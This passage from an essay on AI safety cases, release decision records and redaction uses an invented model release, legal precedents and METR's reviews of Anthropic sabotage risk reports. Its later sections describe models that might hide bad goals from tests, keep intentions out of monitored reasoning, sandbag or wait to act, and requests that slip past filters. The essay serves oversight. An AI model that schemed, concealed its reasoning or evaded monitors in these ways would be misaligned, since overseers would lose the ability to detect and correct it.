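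Somebody then has to accept or refuse the remaining risk. British defence contractors must reduce each risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Ministry of Defence guidance also requires an explanation of why other ways of reducing the risk were not practicable, at least when the case cannot show that the system is safe enough. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to do the same, with a named "risk owner" who either accepts the remaining risk or pays for more protection.

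The British rule would be demanding for Heron 2. The company could limit access to vetted laboratories, which would remove most of the doubt about accounts and wordings but lose some sales. To justify a general release, it would have to show that the lost sales and the lost benefits to ordinary users were grossly out of proportion to the danger removed. The company left the option of limited access out of its memo, but the rule would have required it to address that option.

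The guidance also states that a safety case may validly conclude that a system is not safe enough. This is worth stating because a team that has spent months on a case for release, with a launch date set, may not feel free to reach that conclusion.

### How the Nimrod safety case became paperwork

A company can nominally follow the method and learn nothing from it. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. According to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team wrote it, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

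Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, published his findings in October 2009. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave found that it was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". In the quotations in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he explains that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a tick-box exercise. He concluded that careful work would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

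The Nimrod's thirty years of flying showed that fatal fires were not frequent, and might have supported a modest claim about the yearly risk. They could not show that the aircraft had no dangerous fault, because a fault can exist for decades before the right combination of leak and heat occurs. The authors already believed their top claim and had a record that seemed to prove it, so they had little reason to look for defeaters. AI developers are in a similar position whenever they point out that earlier models caused no catastrophe. Their record is much shorter, and each new model differs from the last far more than one Nimrod flight differed from the next.

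Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, noted with approval that the government had accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives its inspectors an appendix on the shortcomings and traps of the Nimrod safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, also proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The name might have reminded authors to look for danger, but Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry and other authorities considered and rejected the idea.

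### Does arguing for safety create bias?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has been a leading critic of safety cases since *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). She thinks the problem is the method itself, not just careless authors. In *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on the System Safety Mailing List, Andrew Rae summarised one of her objections, which is that a safety case draws the regulator into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when the regulator should act as their adversary. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, an author trying to prove that Heron 2 is safe will notice the 2,970 blocked requests but may never read the other 30.

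A related complaint is that employees spend their time on elaborate arguments for safety and little on making the system safe. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls this a "Paperwork Culture" and cites the Nimrod as an example. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly thinks that safety cases for AI have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

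In the same 2014 thread, Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from it too. A contributor to a later discussion on the System Safety Mailing List, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, added that companies present the same material for the same equipment under both systems, and that he saw no systematic bias in how assessors treated it. These replies make it less likely that safety cases are uniquely bad, but assessors could still be biased, since an assessor who shares a bias with everyone around him would not see it.

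Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases and defend them, reject some criticisms because they depend on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write a safety case only at the end of development. But they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writing that researchers have shown that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that few empirical studies have tested whether safety cases work, though practitioners mostly believe they do.

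The objection is a good reason to divide the work differently. The company could assign two people to write the strongest case that Heron 2 is dangerous, with the same access to data and the same standing with the head of safety as the people who wrote the safety case. They would read the 30 requests that got through, and if those shared a wording, they would have found the defeater that invalidates the calculation about accounts. Greenblatt's alternative of simply collecting evidence would not remove the bias, because someone still has to decide which evidence to collect and what it means. A written argument at least lets critics see those decisions.

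### Starting before the model exists

The premise that Habli and colleagues called false for engineering in general is close to true for AI. Habli also co-wrote the 2026 critique, which criticizes AI safety cases for mostly justifying a finished model at release. Feakins and colleagues point out that in other industries the safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers reduced the danger at every stage of design, and tests such as firing birds at the blades are only one part of the argument. AI developers too often argue that a model is safe because they looked for problems at the end and found none.

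In their own example, the top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophe. The argument for that goal addresses two hazards, which are help with weapons of mass destruction and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims its developer did not intend. The case for controlling each hazard covers development, deployment and the period afterwards. For weapons, the developer might first remove dangerous material from the training data. Some would remain, so the developer would also train the model to refuse harmful requests. That training would be imperfect too, so the developer would add further safeguards and record the remaining risk.

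This is better than a case that begins with the final tests, though the comparison with aircraft has limits. AI developers understand why a training choice produces a particular ability much less well than engineers understand why a turbine blade holds together, so a record of careful choices is weaker evidence that the choices worked. The ministry's guidance gives more weight to direct evidence about the product than to appeals to a good development process. Removing dangerous biology from Heron 2's training data would support the case only if tests then showed that the model lacked that knowledge.

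The critique is most persuasive about decisions made before a model is finished. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions, while it strengthened its safeguards. A developer cannot justify starting such a run by citing tests of the model that the run will produce. Buhl and colleagues mentioned in 2024 that safety cases might inform decisions about training, but their main example was the decision to release a model.

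A case for training Heron 3 would need a different top claim, perhaps that the company can train the model for another week without it causing serious harm inside or outside the company. One sub-claim would be that the model cannot reach the internet from its training environment. Another would be that staff would notice a dangerous ability before it became usable. The evidence for this second sub-claim would come from Heron 2 and tests of the partly trained Heron 3, and its main defeater is a sudden jump in ability between two tests. The company could respond by testing every day instead of every week and setting the run to stop automatically if a test is late. Since each week's permission depends on new results, the company would have to add to the safety case as training continues.

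### Results without reasons in published reports

Many of the reports that developers published in 2025 fall short of this method because they give evidence and a verdict but little argument connecting them. In June of that year, Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed the three leading companies' reports in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published by AI Lab Watch. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and so had not crossed its threshold. But its o3 model did so well on one of four biology tests that OpenAI described the test as nearing saturation, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these scores fell short of the threshold, or what scores would have reached it.

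Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet give consistent or complete help with the main obstacles to making such weapons. It published the model's results on six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison. In October, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added the human scores. The model had outperformed experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. The added scores show how much explaining the verdict needed, but they don't prove that Gemini was dangerous, since someone can pass a test without being able to do laboratory work.

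Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests the verdict depended on. It repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but as Stein-Perlman observed, this does not show that Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous abilities. Anthropic also changed its position without explanation. For an earlier model, it had stated that one group of biology tests was no longer valid for ruling out danger, but its next report did not mention this.

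Stein-Perlman's other complaint is that a model may score badly because its testers did not draw out its full ability, a defeater that applies to almost any reassuring test result. Meta reported weak results on cyber tests, and when outside researchers repeated them with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. DeepMind recalculated a score on an AI research test to allow the model several attempts, and it rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. AI Lab Watch acknowledges picking striking examples, because the companies publish too little for a systematic study. Even so, the examples are enough to put the burden on a developer that relies on a low score to explain how hard its testers tried to get a high one.

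Reed and colleagues compared reports more systematically, scoring three from spring 2025 against STREAM, a checklist of 28 items for reporting chemical and biological tests. Two of the three researchers usually scored each test independently, and all three settled disagreements together. They invited the companies to object before finalising the scores. The figures count the items that a report fully or partly satisfied, out of those that applied to the test.

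| Report | Items satisfied |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 on a test of laboratory protocols, 8 of 22 on long-form biological risk questions |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test |

All three scored reports appeared before the checklist, so the companies broke no promise by missing items. The three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could score some items differently. Reporting the number of test questions counts as much towards the score as giving the reasons for the verdict. The score also leaves out attempts by experts to misuse a model and trials on untrained people, which may be the best evidence a company has.

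OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests that o3 was no better. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later ran the harder version they recommend, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably hidden the improvement. In the Heron 2 case, a defeater of this sort would belong beside the evidence, with a note on whether the test could still detect an improvement in capability.

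None of the three reports gave an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's ability, or concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions. Reed and colleagues suspect that companies hesitate to state such conditions because they prefer to weigh all the evidence together and don't want to bind themselves to fixed scores. As a compromise, they propose that a company publish in advance a set of results that would suggest a higher risk, but remain free to revise its interpretation as new information arrives. This would be a small burden on a company. Heron 2's makers, for example, could write before testing that more than 100 successes in 3,000 requests, or a single success by a volunteer, would count against release.

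Some later reports have fixed part of this problem. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex shows which cyber results would have kept the model below the High threshold, and Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report numbers its claims, so critics can dispute specific ones. The weak point is still whether the evidence is sufficient, as it was in OpenAI's verdict on self-improvement and in the February Risk Report that METR criticised.

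## How much of the decision process to record, and what to publish

A safety case can show that the evidence supports the verdict without showing that anyone looked at the evidence before deciding. To check whether anyone did, a reader needs the decision record, and the company has to choose how much of it to keep.

### Three levels of record

The table sets out three amounts of material that a company might keep, using Heron 2 as the example.

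| What the company keeps | What a later reader can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion and its grounds | Whether the test results support the verdict | Whether the head of safety had those results when approving the release |
| The grounds, plus who decided, when, on what material and against which objections | Whether the results came before the approval, and how the company answered the engineer who worried about web search | Objections that nobody wrote down and motives that nobody admitted |
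| The full file of drafts and messages | Whether an earlier draft reached a different verdict, and what people told each other at the time | Whatever people said only aloud |

Much of the benefit of the middle level comes from recording dates. Suppose the head of safety approved the release on 27 February, but the report on the volunteer trial is dated 2 March. Readers given only the grounds will find a sound argument, but with the dates they will also see that the report cannot have been a reason for the approval, unless the head of safety had early results.

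The full file is the best protection against a false reason, as the American census case showed, but it takes a long time to read and can mislead. A release might generate thousands of messages, and a hostile reader could find a joke or an abandoned draft among them to support almost any story. AI may reduce the time needed to read the file. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from its published principles. The same logs could help to establish how the company reached a decision. But Anthropic also warns that advanced models may be able to manipulate evidence, so an investigator could not rely on an AI system's search alone.

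### The FDA's file and the ethics board's minutes

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, requires its staff to keep a file on every significant decision. Under section 10.70 of FDA regulations, as reproduced by FindLaw, the file must contain the evaluations, consultants' opinions and minutes behind the decision. It must also contain individual employees' recommendations, which are to "reveal significant controversies or differences of opinion and their resolution".

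Anyone working on the matter may write a memo giving their own view, and the memo goes in the file. Authors must sign and date their documents and list everyone who received a copy. An author who reports a colleague's opinion must give that colleague the document. Once a document is complete, nobody may alter or remove it, so corrections must go in a new document. Papers that staff leave out of the file "have no status or effect".

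Under this rule, the engineer at Heron 2's developer could explain the problem with web search in their own words, instead of relying on the head of safety's summary. The ban on alterations would matter too, because people at a company often work in shared online documents, where new text replaces the old. The rule about papers outside the file is a good way to stop a company from claiming reasons it never recorded, but it should not let the company dismiss an embarrassing email as unofficial.

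Research ethics boards, which approve studies on human subjects, keep a shorter record. For research that the federal government conducts or supports, the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB records* (2020) requires minutes that show who attended, what the board decided, and how many members voted for, voted against or abstained. The minutes must also summarise the discussion of "controverted issues and their resolution".

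Institutional review boards have often kept poor minutes. According to the FDA's *Minutes of Institutual Review Board (IRB) Meetings* (2017), guidance written with the Office for Human Research Protections, regulators have found boards with no minutes at all, and others that recorded a vote only as "passed unanimously". Under the guidance, minutes need not include a transcript or a list of how each person voted. But if a member leaves the vote because of a conflict of interest, the minutes should name the member and give the reason.

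An AI company would need a broader definition of a controverted issue before copying the ethics boards. The guidance defines it as one that causes dispute among the members during a meeting. A tester's worried email might not qualify, nor might the engineer's objection if the head of safety accepted the gap without debate. The FDA's file rule is better here because any employee working on the matter can put an objection on file, whether or not it starts an argument.

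The minutes must also give the board's reasons for rejecting a study or requiring changes, but they don't have to give reasons for approving one. This makes some sense for ethics boards, since researchers need to know why their study was rejected, and boards can approve only studies that meet criteria already set out in the regulations. An AI company that followed the same rule would have to explain why it refused a release but not why it approved one, even though approvals are usually the more dangerous decisions.

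The two rules also differ on names, since FDA staff sign their documents and board minutes need not show how each member voted. An AI company could reasonably combine these approaches. The person with authority to approve a release should sign the record, because that person answers for the result. The record could report the advisers' votes as a count, with each adviser having the right to attach a signed objection.

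### Reasons written after the decision

A company that keeps no record may try to reconstruct its reasons when someone challenges the decision. American courts have been wary of such reconstructions. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1971, concerned a six-lane motorway through a public park in Memphis. The road would cut off the zoo and destroy 26 acres of the park. The law barred federal money for such a road unless there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Secretary of Transportation approved it but never explained why another route would not do. Opponents suspected that he had merely adopted the city council's view.

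The government responded with sworn statements, prepared for the lawsuit, indicating that the Secretary had made the decision himself and that it was supportable. The court rejected these as "post hoc rationalizations", meaning reasons produced after the decision. It sent the case back for a review based on everything the Secretary had in front of him when he decided. If those papers did not show his reasoning, the trial judge could make the officials testify.

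Courts usually avoid questioning officials about their thought processes. If officials recorded their findings at the time, a challenger must make "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before questioning them. A record made at the time can therefore protect the people who made the decision. Justice Harry Blackmun noted that the Memphis decisions had involved more than one Secretary and an earlier department over more than a decade, which he thought helped to explain the thin record. At an AI company, staff can change almost as completely in a couple of years, and the people who remain may honestly misremember why they approved an earlier model.

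The leading case on reasons given after a decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought preferred shares in it while the commission, which regulates American securities markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The commission accepted that they had acted honestly and paid a fair price. But it refused to let them exchange these shares for shares in the new company, as other preferred shareholders could, because it believed that court precedent forbade such purchases.

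The established decisions did not forbid them. In the Supreme Court, the commission offered a more promising reason, based on its own experience of how much power managers have over the timing of a reorganisation. The justices refused to uphold the order on this ground because the commission had not relied on it when making the decision. The Court said explicitly that it was not demanding "artistic refinement" in the commission's justification (U.S. Supreme Court, 1943). The commission then reconsidered, changed its reasoning and reached the same result, which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in 1947.

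The four years served a purpose, even if a sceptic could call them ritual, because the commission had to decide whether it really believed the new reason and could have changed its mind. Nobody has to make that decision when a lawyer supplies a better reason in court.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule again in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the department had announced that it was ending a programme that let about 700,000 people who had entered the country as children stay and work. In 2018 a new Secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a more detailed memo defending the decision. According to Lawfare, Chief Justice John Roberts disregarded her memo and judged the department on its original reason, because an agency should state its reasons fully the first time. The department could still have made a new decision on new grounds.

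Justice Brett Kavanaugh disagreed. According to a summary by the Federalist Society, he thought the court should have considered the Nielsen memo and that the memo reasonably explained the decision. His view has some force, because Nielsen ran the department and had the authority to end the programme herself. But she presented her memo as an explanation of the earlier decision instead of making a new one.

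None of this binds a private company. The rule is unusual even in American public law, as Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*. Courts regularly uphold statutes for reasons Congress never gave, and an appeal court can affirm a lower court's correct result even if the lower court's reasons were wrong.

An AI company should date each reason it gives for a decision, so that readers can tell which late reasons to ignore for the question they are asking. A trial that finished in April is as useful as one that finished in February for judging whether Heron 2 is safe enough to keep on sale, but it cannot help a reader judge whether the company made a sound decision in February. When the company finds a better reason, it should leave the old record unchanged and add a new entry: "On 20 April we reviewed the release and approved it again, on different grounds."

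### What AI developers have to record

Anthropic's specialists draft each Risk Report and then collect comments from colleagues, who look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then promptly send their decisions, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

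The best part of this procedure is that the board receives the criticism with the report, so members can read the original objection instead of an executive's account of it. But the policy does not require anyone to answer the objections in writing, whereas the FDA must do so when it records how a dispute ended. If ten employees thought the biology tests were too easy, the board could learn of their objection without learning why the chief executive disagreed. The public version of the report does not have to mention the objection.

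The board and the Trust usually receive the material after the executives have approved the report, except when the case leans heavily on marginal risk. They can hold the executives to account, but the release may already have happened. Anthropic also lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and it gives the board quarterly updates on these reports, including those it could not substantiate. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures. Records matter for this check because an outsider cannot easily confirm that someone considered an objection if the company wrote nothing down.

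Signatories to the EU Code of Practice must keep detailed descriptions of their model evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. American ethics boards need to keep records for only three years after a study ends. The longer period suits AI better, because stolen model weights could cause harm years after the company has withdrawn the product. The Code does not specify that signatories' records of key decisions should include dissent.

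The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have required developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, and to keep these records for five years beyond the model's deployment. Later amendments rewrote the act to resemble California's SB 53 and appear to have removed this duty. They seem to have kept a narrower duty to retain the unredacted text of anything published with redactions, which does not help someone repeat a test that the company never described.

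### When having to justify a decision improves it

Expecting to explain a decision can change how people make it, so keeping records can do more than satisfy outsiders. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability made people think harder and more self-critically only under fairly specific conditions. People had to know before they formed an opinion that they would have to explain it. Their audience had to be well informed, interested in accuracy, and more concerned with how they reasoned than with the result. They also did better when they didn't know the audience's views and accepted that it had a legitimate reason to ask.

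Under other conditions, accountability could make judgment worse. People who knew their audience's opinion tended to move towards it, and people who had already committed themselves tended to look for arguments in their own defence. In some experiments, people who expected to justify their predictions thought carefully but gave more weight to irrelevant information, apparently because they were trying to use all the information they had.

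Much of this research consists of laboratory experiments with people who had little at stake, so it can only suggest how executives will behave when a release is worth billions. It still gives a reason to doubt the usual arrangement, in which safety staff write a report for a chief executive who they know wants to release the model. If they start writing after the company has announced a release date, they are also defending a commitment the company has already made.

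The makers of Heron 2 could do better with little extra work. In January, before the test results arrive, they could tell the safety team that a biologist from another organisation will question the team about its methods in February. The team should not know the biologist's views on the release. The company should also judge the team by how well it investigated the risk, because a team that expects praise for a launch has a reason to find the model safe.

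### What a fuller record costs

People who expect others to read their words may become guarded. An engineer who knows any message could appear in court might call a colleague instead, or decide not to raise a doubt that is still vague. This would be a serious loss, because vague doubts are sometimes the first sign of a problem. The effect is probably strongest when a company stores everything. If the minutes only summarise a dispute, people can argue freely and then agree on a paragraph describing where they differed.

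Detail also takes effort. When regulators were drafting guidance on ethics board minutes, PRIM&R, an organisation for people who work in research ethics, warned that too much attention to "detailed" documentation could waste the boards' time. According to PRIM&R's *OHRP and FDA Release Final Guidance on IRB Meeting Minutes*, the organisation objected to a provision that minutes should be detailed enough for regulators to determine whether a board had complied with the rules. That provision would have encouraged boards to write for an inspector, although minutes also have to inform members who missed the meeting. The regulators then softened several of their recommendations on detail.

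Lawyers may have a stronger objection. If Heron 2 contributes to an attack, the victims' lawyers will want the memo in which the head of safety "accepted the gap" in testing. But a company without that memo is not necessarily legally safer. Its staff may still have to testify, and their messages may survive without an explanation of how the company dealt with the problem. A dated record of the objection and the answer would also support a good-faith defence under SB 53, if the answer was sensible.

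A cautious company might try to avoid the problem by sending its safety discussions through lawyers, because American courts protect many confidential communications about legal advice. This could prevent the company from showing outsiders its real reasons without risking that protection. It would also teach engineers to treat a safety concern as a legal threat.

Whether a decision should wait for its full written record depends on the kind of decision. A company that has just discovered a danger should restrict the model first, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026, and write the full record later. A dated note of three or four lines is enough to start with. A release is seldom as urgent. Writing a page to record the decision should take a few hours once the evidence is ready, and it is useful to delay the release until then.

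These drawbacks are mostly reasons not to compile the full file for every decision. A company can write the middle-level record each time and leave the drafts and messages where they are for a fixed period, to be opened only for a formal investigation. It would then have the evidence to test an accusation of bad faith, and staff would not have to write each message as if it would be published.

### A minimum record

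The following record, also invented, would be enough for the release of Heron 2. It accompanies the rewritten verdict and the safety case, so it does not repeat them.

> On 27 February, the head of safety decided to release Heron 2, version 2.0, through our own app on 3 March, with the biology filters on. Six people attended the meeting, and the attached list gives their names and roles. The head of sales left before the vote because her bonus depends on the release date. Of the four remaining advisers, three favoured release and one opposed it. By 25 February, everyone had the filter test (19 February), the volunteer trial (23 February) and the security firm's report (24 February). An engineer objected that nobody had tested the model with web search. The app has no web search, and adding it would end this approval. One of the outside biologists objected that four days was too short and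 that the model had correctly explained why her experiment failed. We agree, so we no longer claim that the model is weak at troubleshooting, and we rely on the filters instead. Her memo is attached. We considered releasing the model only to vetted laboratories, but rejected this because thousands of teachers and small clinics would lose access, and we judge the remaining risk from the filtered app to be very small. There was also pressure to release in March, because the chief executive had told investors in January to expect it. The head of safety would have delayed the release if any volunteer had obtained a usable protocol. The head of safety signed this record on 27 February, and any correction will go in a new note.

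A reader can now check the order of events and see which criticism changed the company's argument. The biologist's objection led the company to drop a bad reason, and readers would not learn this from a polished safety case. The reader can also dispute the answer about vetted laboratories, perhaps by asking why small clinics could not apply for access.

The entry on other pressures is the hardest to verify, because nobody can prove what the head of safety would have done after a different trial. But an email from early February reading "we ship whatever the volunteers find" would show that the entry was false, and a person who has to sign it may think more carefully about whether it is true. The company should keep the three reports and their raw results for as long as it keeps the record, because a list of documents is of little use without them.

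### What the public version may leave out

Much of this record could go straight into a public report, but not material such as the exact wording of the 30 dangerous requests that got past the filters.

Anthropic says it may redact a Risk Report to comply with the law or a contract, to protect intellectual property, to withhold information that people could use to cause harm, or to protect someone's privacy. It aims to keep redactions to a minimum, but this list of reasons is not exhaustive. California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires them to publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

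Anthropic's grounds are broader in two ways that a company could abuse. First, its intellectual property ground includes "other confidential business information", which could describe almost any unflattering test result. A company would struggle to claim that its model's failure on a safety test was a trade secret, because American law generally requires a trade secret to be valuable because competitors do not know it. Second, the grounds include contracts, which the company partly controls. If Heron 2's makers promise the outside biologists that their findings will remain confidential, the makers create their own reason not to publish them. The contract could instead require the company to publish a fair summary and allow the biologists to object publicly if they think it is unfair.

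Public safety is the strongest reason for withholding information, but it rarely justifies removing a whole finding. Suppose 22 of the 30 successful requests used the same method. The company can withhold the method and still publish that 30 of 3,000 requests succeeded, that 22 of those used the same method, and whether the filters now block it. Readers need these facts to judge the filters, and attackers learn little from them.

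A company should mark and explain each redaction. Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has required it to disclose every redaction in the public version, which it says it already did in its previous report. It also aims to give a brief reason for each, but expects many of these to be "very high-level". SB 53 requires developers to describe the character of what they removed and justify removing it, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator can then compare the two versions, which gives the company a reason to be honest about what it has hidden.

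Readers learn very little from a label such as "redacted for public safety". A better one for Heron 2 would be: "We have removed two paragraphs describing a method that defeated the filters in 22 tests. Publishing them would help attackers. They weaken our case for release." The last sentence is the most valuable because readers learn from it whether the missing evidence supports or weakens the case for release. Neither Anthropic's policy nor SB 53 specifically requires companies to disclose this, but they can almost always do so without revealing the evidence itself.

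Summaries are harder to check than redactions because they can leave things out without marking the omission. Under the EU Code, signatories publish summarised versions of their Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material. A company could drop an entire threat from such a summary, and readers might never notice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) would partly remedy this by having the developer list in its model cards the specific risks it considered and why it included or excluded each. Readers could then at least ask about a risk that appears on the list and nowhere else.

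### Could a public reader still assess the conclusion?

Anthropic treats a Risk Report as "significantly redacted" if the public version omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone who reads only that version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". This is a useful test of whether too much has been removed, and it is better than measuring how much text was redacted because it depends on what the reader can still work out.

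The company could remove ten pages of dangerous requests and the name of its security firm from the Heron 2 safety case, and a reader could still follow the argument. But if it removed the fact that accounts face suspension after five blocked requests, the reader could no longer calculate how many accounts an attacker would need. That omission alone would make the report significantly redacted, even though it was almost complete.

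Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board or its Trust can decide that a report fails the test. All of them have access to the full version, and people who know a missing fact find it hard to imagine not knowing it. The company expects employees with the full text to object if they think the public version is inadequate. But in July 2026 it stopped promising the full text to all staff with regular clearance. It instead promised the full text to at least 200 people and a minimally redacted version to the others. It explained that some information is both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely. This may well be true, but the public version is also most likely to lack that kind of information.

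Failing the test automatically triggers an outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. For less capable models, Anthropic must arrange a review if the Trust requests one, but that review may be private. If the Trust makes no request, Anthropic would not break this part of its policy by publishing a report that readers cannot assess.

A company could make the test more reliable by giving the public version to a qualified researcher who has not seen the full one and asking whether they agree with the verdict and how confident they are. It would then show them the full version under a confidentiality agreement and ask again. If their answer changed substantially, the redactions hid something important, and the company should restore the information or find a safer way to describe it.

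Sometimes a company cannot publish the evidence its verdict depends on. Suppose the verdict that Heron 2's filters are sufficient depended on a secret method of detecting attackers, which would stop working if they knew about it. The company would be right to withhold the method, but the public report would no longer support the verdict. The company should then state in the report that its verdict rests on evidence that public readers cannot check.

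## Reviewing a justification written by someone else

When a company bases its verdict on evidence the public cannot check, an external reviewer with access can examine that evidence and report on it. The reviewer judges the company's written case, which is different from testing the model because a company can make a poor argument for a harmless model.

METR has reviewed two Anthropic reports on sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. A reviewer of any safety case could follow much the same order as these reviews: restate the case, list its main claims, test the information and then the reasoning, decide whether to agree, check the redactions, and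 make recommendations.

### Restating the case and listing its claims

The reviewer should begin by summarising the developer's case without criticising it, and let the developer correct any misreading. For Heron 2, the summary would be that everyone goes through the filters, the filters work, and nobody will steal the weights. If a specialist cannot write a summary like this, the case probably has a gap.

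Next, the reviewer lists the claims that the verdict depends on. For Opus 4.6, METR scored 15 such claims. Two were overall conclusions, and four were general claims, such as that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. Eight concerned particular routes to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models. The last was that low risk on all eight routes means low risk overall. That claim is easy to overlook, but the case fails if a ninth route is dangerous.

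Reviewers should also look for claims that the author has left out. Anthropic's 2025 report based its conclusion partly on the assumption that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, possibly with weaker safeguards. The Opus 4.6 report omitted this assumption, and METR wanted it included because the argument against sabotage at other developers would be much weaker if it were false. Anyone could have found the omission by comparing the two reports, without seeing confidential material.

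### Testing the information, then the reasoning

METR's grid has a column for each of three judgments. For adequacy of information, the reviewer assesses whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily fill. For analytical rigour, the reviewer assesses whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer is only as confident as the evidence allows. For agreement, the reviewer gives their own view of whether strong evidence supports the claim.

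Reviewers then grade each problem by its effect on the report's key conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change it. A significant issue creates meaningful doubt about a claim but leaves the key conclusion standing, and a critical issue is likely to affect the conclusion itself. An invented reviewer might score the Heron 2 safety case like this:

| Claim | Information | Reasoning | Agreement |
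|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses Heron 2 through the filters | Significant issue: the company did not attach its list of account types | No issue | Uncertain |
| An untrained person cannot get enough past the filters | No issue | Significant issue: one shared wording could defeat the account limits | Mostly agree |
| Nobody steals the weights before 3 September | No issue | Minor issue: the security firm did not imitate a government | Agree |

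A single overall mark would not show that the company can fix the problem with account types by sending a document but needs a new experiment or a new safeguard to fix the problem with shared wordings.

Reviewers can test the information they are given by asking for more of it. For the pilot review, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Several items concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to keep them out of its written reasoning, and staff then learn little from monitoring it. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence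 that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

A reviewer who had accepted the first answer would have passed on the company's mistake, even if it was an honest one. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but managed to interview only one, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, particularly since Anthropic found participants by asking for volunteers, though METR could also contact other staff.

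To test the reasoning, the reviewer assumes the evidence is accurate and asks whether the claim could still be false. Anthropic had cited Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR thought this was barely any evidence, because a model can be easy to trick and still be capable. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since it would then get fewer chances to do harm. METR replied that such a model might prefer to avoid detection and wait for a better opportunity.

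### Deciding whether to agree

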